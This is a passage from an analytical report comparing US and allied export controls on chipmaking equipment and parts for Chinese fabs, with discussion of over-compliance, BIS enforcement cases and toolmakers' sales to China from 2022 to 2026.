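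The military trigger may not cover China at all. The regulation's definition of an arms embargo, which EU Monitor reproduces, refers to formal decisions by bodies such as the EU Council, but the EU's embargo on China rests on a political declaration from 1989. One Dutch general licence excludes countries under an arms embargo and then names China separately, which suggests that the Dutch government does not count China as embargoed, although the drafters may only have wanted to avoid doubt. Even if the trigger does cover China, a fab that makes phone processors is not an obvious military user.

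The Dutch government also has a broader power. It tells exporters that it can impose an "ad hoc licensing requirement" on unlisted goods, in which case the foreign ministry contacts the company by telephone and registered letter. It gives weapons of mass destruction as an example, but the foreign minister can also ban exports of unlisted goods, or require a license for them, for reasons of public security.

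The Dutch government could probably use that power to control exports to an advanced fab. It controls chipmaking tools on the same legal basis, so it already accepts that such goods can affect public security. If the United States published a list of covered fabs, Dutch officials could write to the companies that supply those fabs. But until a company gets a letter, it has no duty under this power to work out which fabs are advanced.

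Finland's law is also broad, because it allows a licence requirement for any use that significantly endangers national security. The EU rules may change, since the European Commission (2026) has begun evaluating the whole regulation.

### Japan's 2025 revision

Japan's economy ministry, METI, says its catch-all control requires exporters to apply for a licence for goods that may be used to develop weapons, even if no international agreement restricts them. Until October 2025, a company shipping unlisted goods to China needed a licence on conventional-weapons grounds only if METI had told it to apply for one.

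The revised rules, in force since 9 October 2025, make exporters judge some of these sales themselves. According to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025), the rules separate unlisted goods with a high risk of military use, such as certain semiconductors and machine tools, into a group called "core items", while everything else stays in a general group. The revision also added a "know" condition for conventional weapons, which applies to exports to "general countries", including China. Baker McKenzie's *Updates Regarding Export Controls and Sanctions Against the Russian Federation, etc* (2025) describes the conventional-weapons changes as particularly significant.

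Japanese exporters of core items are now closer to the position of American ones, because they have to assess the customer without waiting for a letter. But they assess something different, and learning that a customer makes 7 nm processors for phones does not by itself create a licence requirement. The rule is less clear if the fab makes chips for missiles, because a spare part helps to make the chip and not the missile, so a careful exporter would ask METI.

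Japan combines this catch-all with a published list. METI's End User List names foreign organisations whose orders need extra checks because of possible links to weapons development. The revision added 87 names, bringing the total to 835 organisations from 15 countries and regions. A Japanese supplier can look up a Chinese chipmaker there, but the list doesn't show which kind of chips the company makes.

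### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires a "situational licence" for unlisted goods if the exporter knows or suspects that the buyer intends to use them for weapons. This test is stricter than the Dutch one because suspicion is enough, but it too applies only when the intended use is weapons. Taiwan's catch-all control likewise covers unlisted goods that may help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles.

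In June 2025 Taiwan added 601 names to its list of entities under export control, including Huawei and SMIC. That brought the total to 10,844, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025). Taiwanese officials said they had drawn mainly on the lists of the United Nations Security Council and friendly countries. Lists thus let one government reuse another's research on companies, which isn't possible with a US catch-all control that names no companies.

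Reports differ on what the listing requires. AP's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to export control list* (2025) said that Taiwanese companies would need a permit before selling goods to the two firms. MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025), summarising the official statement, said they would need one for "controlled items". A Taiwanese company selling ordinary seals to SMIC would therefore need a permit on AP's account, but on MLex's account only if the catch-all applies.

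Taiwan's list, like the US Entity List, names companies rather than fabs. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Economic Affairs updated strategic high technology goods export entity management* (2025), an entry in a database of government measures, records the update as adopted on 15 June 2025 and shows no later change.

### What the tool lists leave out

The same governments are much stricter about particular machines. The Netherlands began requiring export licences for certain deep ultraviolet lithography machines in September 2023 and added more types a year later, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). Reuters' *Netherlands to expand export controls on semiconductor equipment* reported a further expansion from April 2025 and said the original controls followed American pressure.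 Lester's *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explained that the Dutch list now includes lithography, deposition, etching and measurement equipment, and that other EU countries may require licences for the same items.

Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export control list in July 2023. The EU added some chipmaking machines to its common list in November 2025. The European Commission (2025) said that EU members had committed to control additional items as participants in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods.

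These entries can be very specific. One on Germany's national list covers machines that etch straight down into the wafer and have a pulsed radio-frequency source, gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds, and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately controlled temperature elements. A machine with all three features needs a licence for China regardless of what the customer makes, even if it's chips for cars. The entry doesn't cover a machine with only 19 temperature elements, even for a customer that makes 5 nm chips.

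Germany also comes closest to a control on advanced production itself. It requires a licence to export technology for making chips with gate-all-around transistors, a newer design in which the gate surrounds the channel on every side. This includes "process recipes", the settings for a manufacturing step. But the control covers know-how, not goods, and expressly excludes maintenance.

Exporters in these countries can therefore ship most of what a fab regularly buys without a license, including ordinary valves and seals, common gases and chemicals, and machines below the technical thresholds. The exceptions are items named on a control list and exports for which the exporter has a reason to apply the weapons catch-all.

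Dutch controls cover only some servicing. The first Dutch order also covered software specially designed for the listed machines and technology needed to use them, according to Baker McKenzie. An engineer may therefore need a licence to install new software on a controlled machine, but usually not to replace a worn seal. The Netherlands also prohibits technical help with weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them, but that ban doesn't mention chips. This limited coverage is consistent with McGuire's account of allied engineers still working at SMIC and Huawei sites.

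### The same spare part from three countries

A $10,000 valve assembly for an etching machine shows how the systems differ. It is not on the Dutch, EU or Japanese control lists, and its US classification is 3B991. The buyer is a Chinese-owned fab that the supplier can't identify. The supplier knows that the fab makes chips but not whether they are advanced. There is no sign of weapons work, and no government has sent the supplier a letter.

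A company shipping the part from the United States needs a licence under the unknown-node provision and will probably not get one. A Dutch company shipping its own version needs no Dutch licence. A Japanese company doing the same needs no Japanese licence either, but if the part is a core item, the company has to consider whether it might be used for weapons.

US jurisdiction can change the answer for the Dutch and Japanese companies, depending on where the part comes from and who sells it.

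| Sale to the unidentified fab | Dutch or Japanese licence | US licence |
|---|---|---|
| US-made part, shipped from the United States | Does not apply | Yes |
| US-made part, shipped from a Dutch or Japanese warehouse | No | Yes |
| Dutch or Japanese part with $3,000 of controlled US components | No | Yes |
| Dutch or Japanese part with $2,000 of controlled US components | No | No |
| Dutch or Japanese part with no US components, sold by an American company | No | Yes, under the rule on US persons |

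The third and fourth rows fall on either side of the usual 25 percent limit on controlled US content. The fourth row assumes that no foreign direct product rule applies. The Netherlands and Japan are exempt from the rule for Footnote 5 companies. Korea isn't, so a Korean seller may need a US licence if the part falls under that rule and a Footnote 5 company owns the fab. The seller would have to find out who owns the fab, but not what the fab makes.

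If the part were EAR99, the American company could also ship without a licence, as long as it did not know that the fab was advanced. If all three companies then learned that the fab made 7 nm chips, the American company would need a licence, but the other two could keep shipping without one, provided their parts were outside US jurisdiction.

### China's rule for advanced chips

China has its own rule that refers to advanced chip production. In October 2025, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* announced controls on certain rare-earth magnets and sputtering targets, the pieces of metal from which machines deposit thin films on a wafer. Foreign companies would need a Chinese permit even to ship such goods between two other countries if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the goods' value. For example, a $5,000 motor assembly with $10 worth of Chinese dysprosium in its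 magnets would need a permit, because the dysprosium makes up 0.2 percent of its value.

The ministry said it would review applications case by case if the goods were for developing or producing logic chips at 14 nm or below, or memory chips with at least 256 layers. The same review would apply to goods for the equipment and materials used to make those chips. The logic threshold is almost identical to the American one, but the US limit for NAND memory is 128 layers, so a fab making 200-layer memory would be advanced under the US rule but not under the Chinese one.

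The notice covers only listed rare-earth goods, so it is not a catch-all control. Whether a supplier needs a permit depends on what is in the product, and the kind of chip affects only how officials review the application. The supplier therefore doesn't have to investigate the fab to find out whether it needs a permit, only to know which review to expect. Case-by-case review is milder than the US presumption of denial, although China would in principle refuse applications for military uses.

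The notice required each seller to give the next buyer a declaration stating the product's share of Chinese rare earths and the duties that came with it. A company several sales away from the mine would then learn that the control applied, which the US rule leaves suppliers to find out themselves. The declaration would not help an American seal maker, because it passes information from seller to buyer, and the seal maker needs information about the fab from its buyers.

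The rule is not in force. The part on goods made abroad was due to start on 1 December 2025, but China suspended the whole notice on 7 November, according to ChemRadar's *Announcement No. 61 of 2025 of the Ministry of Commerce* (2025). The suspension was to last until 10 November 2026. On 9 November 2026 the ministry extended it to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The US suspension of the 50 percent ownership rule is due to end the same day.

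The suspension never covered China's earlier controls on seven rare earths, which date from April 2025. Asiatopro's *中国のレアアース輸出規制はいま何が有効か* (2026), a Japanese guide to the rules, listed them as still in force in September 2026. A magnet maker in China that uses dysprosium may therefore still need a licence to export to a foreign toolmaker, regardless of which chips the toolmaker's customers make.

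## Why do firms refuse sales that the law allows?

An American firm can often ship ordinary goods to an unfamiliar Chinese fab without a licence, much as a Dutch or Japanese firm can. Some firms refuse these orders anyway, a practice known as over-compliance. A public list might bring back some of this lawful trade by giving firms better information about fabs.

### What counts as over-compliance

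A supplier over-complies if, given what it knows, it could lawfully make a sale without a licence or under one it already holds, but refuses out of caution or to save the cost of checking. Refusing an order because the buyer pays late, or because the supplier lacks a required licence, is not over-compliance.

The same refusal can therefore be compliance for one product and over-compliance for another. The examples below assume that the buyer is not on any list and that BIS has not sent the supplier a notice.

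| What the supplier sells and knows | Licence needed? | Refusing to ship without a licence is |
|---|---|---|
| 3B991 parts, fab's node unknown | Yes | Compliance |
| 3B991 parts, fab known to make only older chips | No | Over-compliance |
| EAR99 pump oil, node unknown, no warning signs | No | Over-compliance |
| EAR99 pump oil, node unknown, unresolved warning sign | Possibly | What BIS advises |
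| EAR99 pump oil, fab known to be advanced | Yes | Compliance |

Industry comments often mix up the first and third rows. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that a company that could not identify a fab would most likely "over-comply" and abandon the sale, or apply for a licence and risk losing the business through delay. For a seller of pump oil, that would be over-compliance. For a seller of 3B991 parts, the unknown-node provision already forbids the sale without a licence. If the fab turns out to make only 28 nm chips, harmless trade has still been lost, but because of the rule rather than over-compliance.

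Some refusals fall between turning down a prohibited sale and turning down a permitted one. A parts seller may know too little to ship lawfully, but a few phone calls it chose not to make could have told it enough to make the sale lawful.

### What a mistake can cost

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can fine a company up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to its *Penalties*. The dollar figure dates from January 2025. It normally rises with inflation every year, but the government cancelled the 2026 increase because it lacked price data for October 2025, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

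The maximum penalty is twice the transaction's value for transactions above about $187,000 and a fixed amount for smaller ones. On a $60,000 order, that fixed amount is more than six times the price. If the supplier sends the order in five shipments and BIS treats each one as a violation, the maximum is almost $1.9 million.

Under the U.S. Code, criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation apply only to people who act "willfully". Civil fines have no such condition, so a company can be fined for an honest mistake.

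Under the fab control, sellers of 3B991 parts have the most reason to be cautious, because they can break the rule without knowing what the fab makes. A seller of EAR99 goods does not break the rule if it has no reason to suspect that the fab makes advanced chips.

Suppliers also have to expect BIS to judge them in hindsight. By the time it investigates a shipment, BIS may already know from a teardown that the fab was making 7 nm chips, so a job advertisement that a sales engineer ignored will look more significant. The case may also come years later. BIS penalised the toolmaker Applied Materials in 2026 for conduct that began in 2020, and quoted its managers' emails in a public order.

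For a large exporter, the worst outcome may be losing its export privileges, which would bar it from any dealings in exports subject to the EAR. Applied Materials, for example, earned about 90 percent of its revenue abroad.

### The Applied Materials case

On 25 September 2020, BIS told Applied Materials that it needed a licence to send certain goods, including 3B991 equipment, to SMIC. On 18 December, BIS put SMIC and several subsidiaries on the Entity List, which extended the requirement to everything subject to the EAR.

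Applied Materials made ion implanters, machines that drive charged atoms into a wafer, in Gloucester, Massachusetts. It applied for licences to keep sending them to SMIC. While it waited, it began shipping partly built machines to its subsidiary in South Korea, which finished and tested them, then sent them to SMIC. The company believed the work in Korea made the machines foreign. BIS disagreed, because production had started in the United States and virtually all the parts came from there.

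The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* lists 56 violations between 8 November 2020 and 18 July 2022, including two attempts. The equipment involved was worth $126,250,150. Applied Materials admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252,500,300, exactly twice that value. This was the second-highest penalty BIS had ever imposed, according to its *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). BIS also imposed a three-year denial of export privileges but suspended it on condition that the company pay the fine and complete two audits.

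The case concerned a listed buyer, SMIC, and all the shipments took place before the fab control existed. Applied Materials needed a licence first because of the letter and then because of SMIC's listing, whatever chips SMIC made with the machines, so it did not have to work out what a factory produced.

Two smaller cases in 2026 also involved SMIC companies on the Entity List. In January the German engineering company Exyte agreed to pay $1.5 million. Distributors working with its Shanghai subsidiary had delivered more than 800 items, such as flowmeters and voltage protectors, to SMIC's Beijing company (Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape*). The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke noted that all the goods were EAR99 and that Exyte had reported itself.

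In April, BIS settled with Coastal PVA Technology, a small California maker of the soft brushes that clean wafers after etching. According to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer That Exported EAR99 Technology* (2026), Coastal sold EAR99 brushes and related products to two SMIC companies between 2021 and 2024, mostly through distributors. BIS suspended the fine for a year because Coastal had little ability to pay it.

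| Company | Goods | Value | Penalty | Penalty as a multiple of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | 3B991 ion implanters | $126.3 million | $252.5 million | 2.0 |
| Exyte | EAR99 factory equipment | About $2.8 million | $1.5 million | About 0.5 |
| Coastal PVA | EAR99 brushes | $400,088 | $1.7 million, suspended | About 4.2 |

BIS pursues sales of EAR99 goods, so a maker of seals or solvents that reads about Coastal may well conclude that selling ordinary goods offers little protection. But Coastal and Exyte supplied companies whose names were on a public list, so their cases don't show how BIS would treat a supplier that misjudged an unlisted fab.

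The people who approve sales have personal reasons for caution. BIS announced that the compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the Applied Materials shipments no longer worked at the company. A compliance manager may lose their job for approving a bad sale, while blocking a good one probably costs the firm a little profit that nobody traces back to the manager.

### A model of the decision

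Suppose a firm would earn $60,000 from an EAR99 order for a Chinese fab. It thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the fab is covered and, if it is, a 20 percent chance of a penalty. It expects a penalty case to cost $10 million in all. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.20 × $10 million, or $100,000. This is more than the sale would earn, so the firm refuses.

If the firm thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that the fab is covered, its expected loss is $20,000 and it sells. At 3 percent, the expected loss equals the gain from the sale.

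The numbers are invented, and the $10 million figure is questionable. If the order is priced at $150,000, the maximum fine for one violation is $374,474. If the firm stood to lose only that much, its expected loss would be about $3,700 and it would readily sell. For the firm to refuse at a 5 percent chance, it has to expect a case to cost at least $6 million, including lawyers, an investigation into years of other shipments, damage to its reputation and perhaps the loss of its export privileges. In this model, the fine matters much less to the firm's decision than these other possible losses.

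The 20 percent figure is also questionable. A firm that sees only a 5 percent chance that the fab is covered doesn't "know" that it is, so the shipment is lawful even if the fab turns out to be advanced. The 20 percent therefore has to be the chance that BIS discovers the sale and also finds something in the firm's files that looks like evidence of knowledge. For a firm with good records, 2 percent might be more realistic, which would cut the expected loss to $10,000.

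The model leaves out several other things. It covers only a single sale, although refusing a regular customer could mean losing ten such orders. It assumes that the firm cares only about averages, but a small company that couldn't survive a $10 million loss might refuse even at 1 percent. It places no value on keeping supplies away from an advanced fab, which is the purpose of the rule. It also includes only two choices, although the firm could investigate the fab or apply for a licence.

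Judging by the model, a public list would have to be nearly complete to change such a firm's mind. In the earlier example, with 30 of 100 fabs covered, the firm would be barely willing to sell to an unlisted fab if BIS had named 28 of the 30, because the remaining risk that the fab is covered would be slightly under 3 percent. If BIS had named only five, the firm would still refuse, even though the law allows the sale.

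### The costs of checking and waiting

Investigating a fab often makes more sense than refusing the sale. Suppose the same firm can pay $15,000 for research that will settle what the fab makes. There is a 95 percent chance that the fab is not covered and the firm can earn its $60,000, so its average earnings are $57,000. After paying for the research, it expects to be $42,000 better off than if it had refused.

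The research costs the same for a small order. If the order would earn only $10,000, the average gain is $9,500, so the research isn't worth buying. Over-compliance should therefore be most common for small orders, new customers and cheap goods, unless the firm can spread the cost over later sales. The Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS in 2023 that the cost of compliance already exceeded the profit on a legitimate item in some cases and discouraged lawful sales.

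Applying for a licence also takes time and work. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained in January 2024 that many companies had waited years for licences and that preparing thousands of applications was a massive burden. It also said that companies could judge whether BIS was likely to license a product only through rumours and market research, and it asked for a public register of licences by product. While a company waits for a licence, a foreign competitor that doesn't need one can promise the customer a delivery date.

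A seller can lose business while it waits for a licence. Internal emails show that in January 2021, while Applied Materials' licence applications were pending, a manager warned that several competitors were telling SMIC they could deliver immediately. The company expected never to win back any business it lost. Applied Materials did need a licence, but a seller that applies for an unnecessary one "to be safe" runs the same risk.

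Firms also worry about future rules. Mary Thornton of the chip association told a BIS advisory committee in December 2023 that uncertainty about future controls was at an "all-time high", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Control Uncertainty Is at ‘All Time High,’ Chip Industry Official Says* (2023). She said that even a rumour of new controls could lead customers to replace American chips. A supplier might reasonably decline a currently lawful five-year service contract with a DRAM fab because BIS changed its DRAM test twice in two months.

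### What happened after October 2022

Some companies stopped lawful business when the chip rules appeared. One commenter told BIS that the government had forced companies to end "non-listed activities" already under way in China, which disrupted supply chains. BIS replied that it regretted that companies "may have paused or ceased activities" the rule did not restrict. It did not say how many companies were affected or estimate the lost sales.

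Some of the disruption came from the rule itself. BIS acknowledged in the same reply that its original temporary licence had been too narrow to prevent other unintended effects. Tim Mooney, the BIS official who discussed listing fabs in January 2024, recalled that the agency had "definitely scrambled" to write authorisations for individual companies, according to Export Compliance Daily. Companies that needed one of those authorisations weren't over-complying when they stopped work.

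The best-documented case is Nexcel Electronic Technology, a US company that designed crystal pullers for customers in China. These machines grow the silicon ingots used to make wafers. Nexcel told BIS that the October rule covered its entire business, that it had ordered its engineers to stop work and that it would have to close within a week and a half without a licence. Export Compliance Daily's *US Chip Company Receives 4-Year BIS License to Avoid Shutdown* (2022) reported that Nexcel applied on 31 October 2022 and received a four-year licence on 11 December.

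Beth Pride, a trade consultant who worked on the application, said a licensing officer had told the company that BIS never intended the rule to cover its services. But BIS had written the rule too broadly, and its wording did require a licence, so Nexcel had read it correctly and was not over-complying. Nexcel came under the provision on Chinese toolmaking, not the one on fabs. At the time, the toolmaking provision applied to developing or producing 3B991 equipment in China, whatever chips the equipment would help make.

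A smaller part of the same case fits the definition better. Nexcel already had a licence to sell some other goods to a Chinese customer, but it didn't know whether the licence was still valid under the new rule. BIS confirmed several weeks later that it was. Nexcel estimated that the delay held up 27 days of sales, which apparently would have been lawful.

### Did guidance solve the problem?

BIS said in October 2023 that it shared the concern about over-compliance with the fab control and applications for unnecessary licences. It had seen similar problems after expanding its military end-user controls, but said they "were reduced considerably" once it published explanations and answers to common questions. It expected the same to happen with the chip rules.

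The comparison is weaker than BIS suggested. BIS gave no figures for the earlier improvement, and the military rule came with a published list of companies as well as guidance, so either could have helped. Although guidance can make clear that a supplier may ship EAR99 oil to a fab whose node it doesn't know, a supplier of machine parts can't use guidance to find out what the fab makes.

Early reports on the forecast differed. In December 2023, Thornton said that the industry was still "struggling to understand" the rules. The following month, Mooney said that BIS seemed to be hearing about fewer unintended effects than in 2022, and urged companies to contact the agency if a rule affected them in a way it probably hadn't intended. Both could be right. Companies had had a year to learn the rules, and BIS had corrected some of its mistakes, but a count of complaints doesn't include firms that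 decline orders without telling anyone.

Licence statistics don't capture the sales a firm refuses when no licence is needed, so much of the evidence comes from industry comments. The chip association wrote in 2023 that many small and medium-sized companies, and even some large multinationals, would either be unsure whether they were complying or restrict legitimate trade out of caution. It thought the "psychological impact" might far exceed the direct effect of the rules, because foreign companies were removing American parts from their products even when no control applied.

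The association wanted looser rules, and it offered these as general observations without counting the lost sales. They plausibly describe what happens but give little indication of how often. A foreign manufacturer may also drop an American part for ordinary commercial reasons, such as price, and avoiding future US controls can be sensible even if the part is lawful today.

### The comparison with sanctions

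Banks are a more familiar example of over-compliance. A bank may earn a few dollars from a transfer but risk an enormous fine if the money belongs to a sanctioned party. Some banks therefore turn away whole countries or types of customer, including charities whose payments the sanctions allow. This is called "de-risking", a word the chip association also used to describe foreign companies avoiding American parts.

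Part of the explanation also applies to chip suppliers. When the possible loss is large and every check costs about the same, firms refuse small transactions first. Like banks, suppliers bear the consequences of a forbidden transaction, but others bear part of the harm from refusing a lawful one.

Sanctions, however, usually name their targets, so a bank mainly has to find out who is behind a payment. A fab's supplier may know exactly who the customer is and still not know what it makes. A toolmaker's orders are also far larger than most bank transfers, which makes it more worthwhile to research the customer, and the toolmaker may have spent years winning that customer. A distributor that sells thousands of cheap valves is more like a bank. Because suppliers differ in this way, it would be unwise to apply a refusal rate from banking to the whole chip industry.

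### When firms ship what they shouldn't

Complicated rules can also lead to the opposite error, under-compliance, in which a firm ships goods without a required licence. Applied Materials is a good example because it had plenty of expertise, having applied for more than 1,100 export licences, including over 100 for SMIC and its subsidiaries between 2020 and 2022.

The company's trade specialists decided that a machine became foreign if the work in Korea "substantially transformed" it, a customs-law test that appears nowhere in the EAR. They drew up a checklist that gave a lot of weight to the hours of labour in Korea. The company's system automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, and staff manually overrode the block when a machine passed the checklist. BIS called this a misunderstanding, which was not a legal defence.

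The money at stake probably made the mistake easier to believe. Applied Materials estimated that losing all of SMIC's business would cost it more than $1 billion a year. In the model above, a firm facing an expected loss of $100,000 refuses an order that would earn $60,000 but accepts one that would earn $500,000. The same doubt about a rule may plausibly stop a small sale but not a large one, although a larger order can also bring a larger fine.

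The penalty may make other companies more cautious. The law firm ArentFox Schiff said the case raised significant questions about how companies should treat goods they assemble abroad. BIS based its decision on machines that had little or no foreign content, and it confirmed that the minimum-content rule still covers genuinely foreign products. A manufacturer that can't tell whether its products count as foreign might give up lawful sales to avoid risking a penalty.

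Other firms don't know that a rule applies to them. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, quoted a warning that businesses outside the United States may not realise that the rules cover re-exports and transfers within a country. In the Exyte case, the Bureau of Industry and Security found that the company's compliance programme had not properly dealt with local distributors who delivered goods to a listed customer.

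According to BIS, Coastal either had no formal export compliance procedures or was unaware that it needed a licence. Coastal sold brushes to SMIC's two Beijing companies for three years, sometimes shipping to them directly, and both companies were on the Entity List the whole time. A public list of fabs would not have helped a supplier that wasn't checking the existing lists.

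## How has trade changed, and how much of the change is due to uncertainty?

Chinese chipmakers bought far more foreign equipment in the two years after the October 2022 rules than before. However, research on earlier US export controls found that American suppliers also lost Chinese customers the controls did not cover. Uncertainty about the rules may therefore have reduced some lawful trade even while total sales grew. This effect is hard to measure because trade statistics don't include orders that suppliers turn down.

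### Sales of machines to China

Five toolmakers sell an estimated 80 to 85 percent of the world's chipmaking machines: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The House Select Committee on the CCP collected sales figures from all five. In 2024 the companies sold $38 billion of machines and services to China, 66 percent more than in 2022, and China's share of their revenue rose from about 25 percent to 39 percent.

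Part of that rise came from weak demand elsewhere. The committee's percentages imply that the five companies' sales outside China fell from about $69 billion to $59 billion. If those sales had held steady, China's share in 2024 would have been about 36 percent, so most of the increase came from higher sales in China.

| Company | China's share of revenue |
|---|---|
| All five | 25% in 2022, 39% in 2024 |
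| Applied Materials | 36% in 2024, 29% in the quarter to October 2025 |
| Lam Research | 26% in 2023, 42% in 2024, 43% in the quarter to September 2025, 26% in the quarter to June 2026, 35% in the quarter to September 2026 |
| KLA | About 40% in 2024 |
| ASML | 36% in 2024, 24% in the first quarter of 2025, about 20% expected for 2026 |
| Tokyo Electron | 44% in 2024 |

The annual figures are for the companies' fiscal years, which end at different times. The 2024 shares for Applied Materials, ASML and Tokyo Electron come from Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). Lam's 2023 and 2024 shares are derived from the committee's data. KLA's share is the rough figure McGuire gave for every major toolmaker.

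Lam's sales to China were about a quarter higher in the September 2026 quarter than a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026) reported that they reached $2.89 billion but made up a smaller share of Lam's revenue. The share fell because total revenue grew faster, from about $5.3 billion to the $8.22 billion reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lam Research beat estimates but shares sold off after Q1 2027 filing* (2026). Lam still said that US licence rules had reduced its revenue in China, which could be true if its sales there would otherwise have grown faster.

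Applied Materials' sales to China fell by about a third between the first quarter of fiscal 2024 and the last quarter of fiscal 2025. China's share of its revenue fell from a peak of 45 percent to 29 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Applied Materials Stock Fell Over 4% After Hours Despite Q4 Beat*, while total revenue was a little under $7 billion in both quarters. The company's chief executive, Gary Dickerson, said in a call transcribed by MarketBeat (2025) that several changes in trade rules had shrunk the market the company could reach in China.

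Demand for AI chips has since raised sales outside China. Applied's quarterly revenue rose 53 percent in a year to $10.41 billion, according to Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026). If its sales to China had stayed the same, China's share of its revenue would have dropped from 29 to 19 percent without any new restriction.

### Where the machines come from

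McGuire told Congress that in 2024 the three American toolmakers sold over $20 billion of tools to China, ASML over $11.5 billion and Tokyo Electron over $5.5 billion. The American companies therefore made a little more than half of the five companies' sales to China.

These figures classify companies by the location of their headquarters. Customs statistics go by where a machine was made, so a machine that Lam builds in Malaysia counts as a Malaysian export. CSIS reported that American toolmakers greatly expanded production abroad over about five years so they could keep shipping to China without breaking the letter of US law. A researcher who looked only at US customs data could mistake this shift in production for a loss of customers.

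Chinese toolmakers are growing from a low base. They had 14 percent of their home market in 2023, up from 6 percent in 2020, and 3.2 percent of the world market, up from 1.3 percent, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. The gains were mainly in machines other than lithography. US controls may have helped by giving Chinese fabs a reason to buy local machines, but China had already set targets in 2015 for replacing foreign equipment. The government has also put about $100 billion into the industry through its main chip fund.

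### What each explanation predicts

The rules can change trade in several ways, and each should leave a different pattern.

| Explanation | Pattern in the data |
|---|---|
| BIS refuses or delays licences | US sales of restricted goods to covered or listed fabs drop once the rule takes effect |
| Fabs stockpile before a new rule | Orders surge before the rule, then fall below their earlier level |
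| Fabs switch suppliers | US firms lose orders while foreign rivals sell more of the same goods to the same fabs |
| Foreign toolmakers remove US parts | US component makers lose orders from foreign toolmakers whose own sales are steady |
| Suppliers over-comply | US sales of goods that need no licence drop at fabs outside the rule |

Several of these can happen to one order, for example when a licence delay sends the customer to a Japanese rival.

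### Refused and delayed licences

Between 2022 and 2024, the three American toolmakers' sales to Chinese companies that were restricted at the time of sale fell by 56 percent, to $786 million. The House Select Committee on the CCP counts a company as restricted if it or a known affiliate is on the Entity List, the Defense Department's list of Chinese Military Companies or a Treasury list that limits investment. The fall is roughly what lawful denial would produce, although some of the companies were on lists that don't require an export licence.

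BIS refused fewer licences outright than the drop might suggest. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its restricted affiliates between 2021 and 2024. BIS approved 110, denied 22 and returned 32 without a decision, and the other 32 were still pending. Another toolmaker filed 66 applications, of which BIS approved 39 and denied 5. These figures count applications, not sales, so a few denials could cover more trade than all the approvals. They also reflect the permissive policy that BIS applied to SMIC after listing it in 2020.

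Companies sometimes estimate the cost of a rule themselves. Applied Materials expected expanded US controls to reduce its fiscal 2026 revenue by about $600 million, or about 2 percent of its annual revenue at the time, according to Particle.news' *Applied Materials Beats Q4, Lifts Outlook as China Curbs Darken 2026*. The company also left about $110 million of products unshipped in the quarter to October 2025, probably mostly because of the 50 percent ownership rule, which was in force for the last weeks of that quarter. Such estimates can include over-compliance, because a company that can't establish who owns a customer may stop shipping even when the rule doesn't apply.

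### Sales to companies not yet restricted

American toolmakers sold much more to companies that the government restricted later than to companies it had already restricted. In 2024, two of them together earned 20 percent of their worldwide revenue from companies that were restricted by February 2025, but only 2 percent from companies already restricted at the time of sale.

Lam's sales changed the most. The share of its China revenue from companies that were already restricted fell from 29 percent in 2023 to 7 percent in 2024, while the share from companies restricted later rose from about 10 percent to about 52 percent. The committee suggested that Lam may have redirected sales from restricted customers to companies that were taking over their role. It did not allege that any sale was illegal.

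Some of the increase in toolmakers' sales to restricted companies could have come simply from those companies building new production lines. CXMT, which the committee counts as restricted, nearly tripled its capacity between 2022 and 2024.

Either way, the big toolmakers were evidently not avoiding every Chinese fab that might cause them trouble. This is evidence against widespread over-compliance among these companies, which have large orders to protect and staff who can investigate customers. We can infer little from this about firms that sell parts such as seals through distributors.

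### Stockpiling

ASML's sales are the clearest sign of stockpiling. China bought 26 percent of the immersion lithography machines that ASML sold in fiscal 2022, 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted three of the better models. Chinese orders for two of them fell to zero in 2024, while orders for the NXT:1980i, an older model still available to most fabs, nearly tripled.

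The timing fits a rush to buy machines before the next restriction, but Chinese companies were also building many fabs that needed machines. Almost 60 percent of the fabs for older chips that started production worldwide between 2023 and 2025 were in China, according to McGuire. A company equipping a new 28 nm fab would have bought immersion machines even if it expected no new rules.

Spare parts sales could help distinguish stockpiling from use. Stored machines don't need replacement seals, so if sales of machines rose much faster than sales of parts and servicing, many of the machines were probably in storage. If parts sales caught up within a year or two, the fabs were probably using the machines.

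The fall in China's share of ASML's sales since 2024 also fits stockpiling, because a fab that has bought three years' worth of machines can stop ordering for a while. Researchers who compared 2024 with 2026 could therefore attribute the whole drop to the latest rules, even if part of it came from customers having bought early.

### Switching suppliers

American sales to restricted companies fell while foreign sales rose. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their annual revenue from companies that were restricted at the time of sale, to $2.98 billion for ASML and $1.23 billion for Tokyo Electron.

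American sales to these companies fell by about $1 billion, while the two foreign toolmakers' sales rose by at least $2.8 billion, so the foreign firms' gains were not simply business taken from the Americans. Most of ASML's revenue comes from lithography machines, which none of the three American companies makes. Tokyo Electron is more likely to have taken business from them because it competes with them directly in etching, deposition and cleaning.

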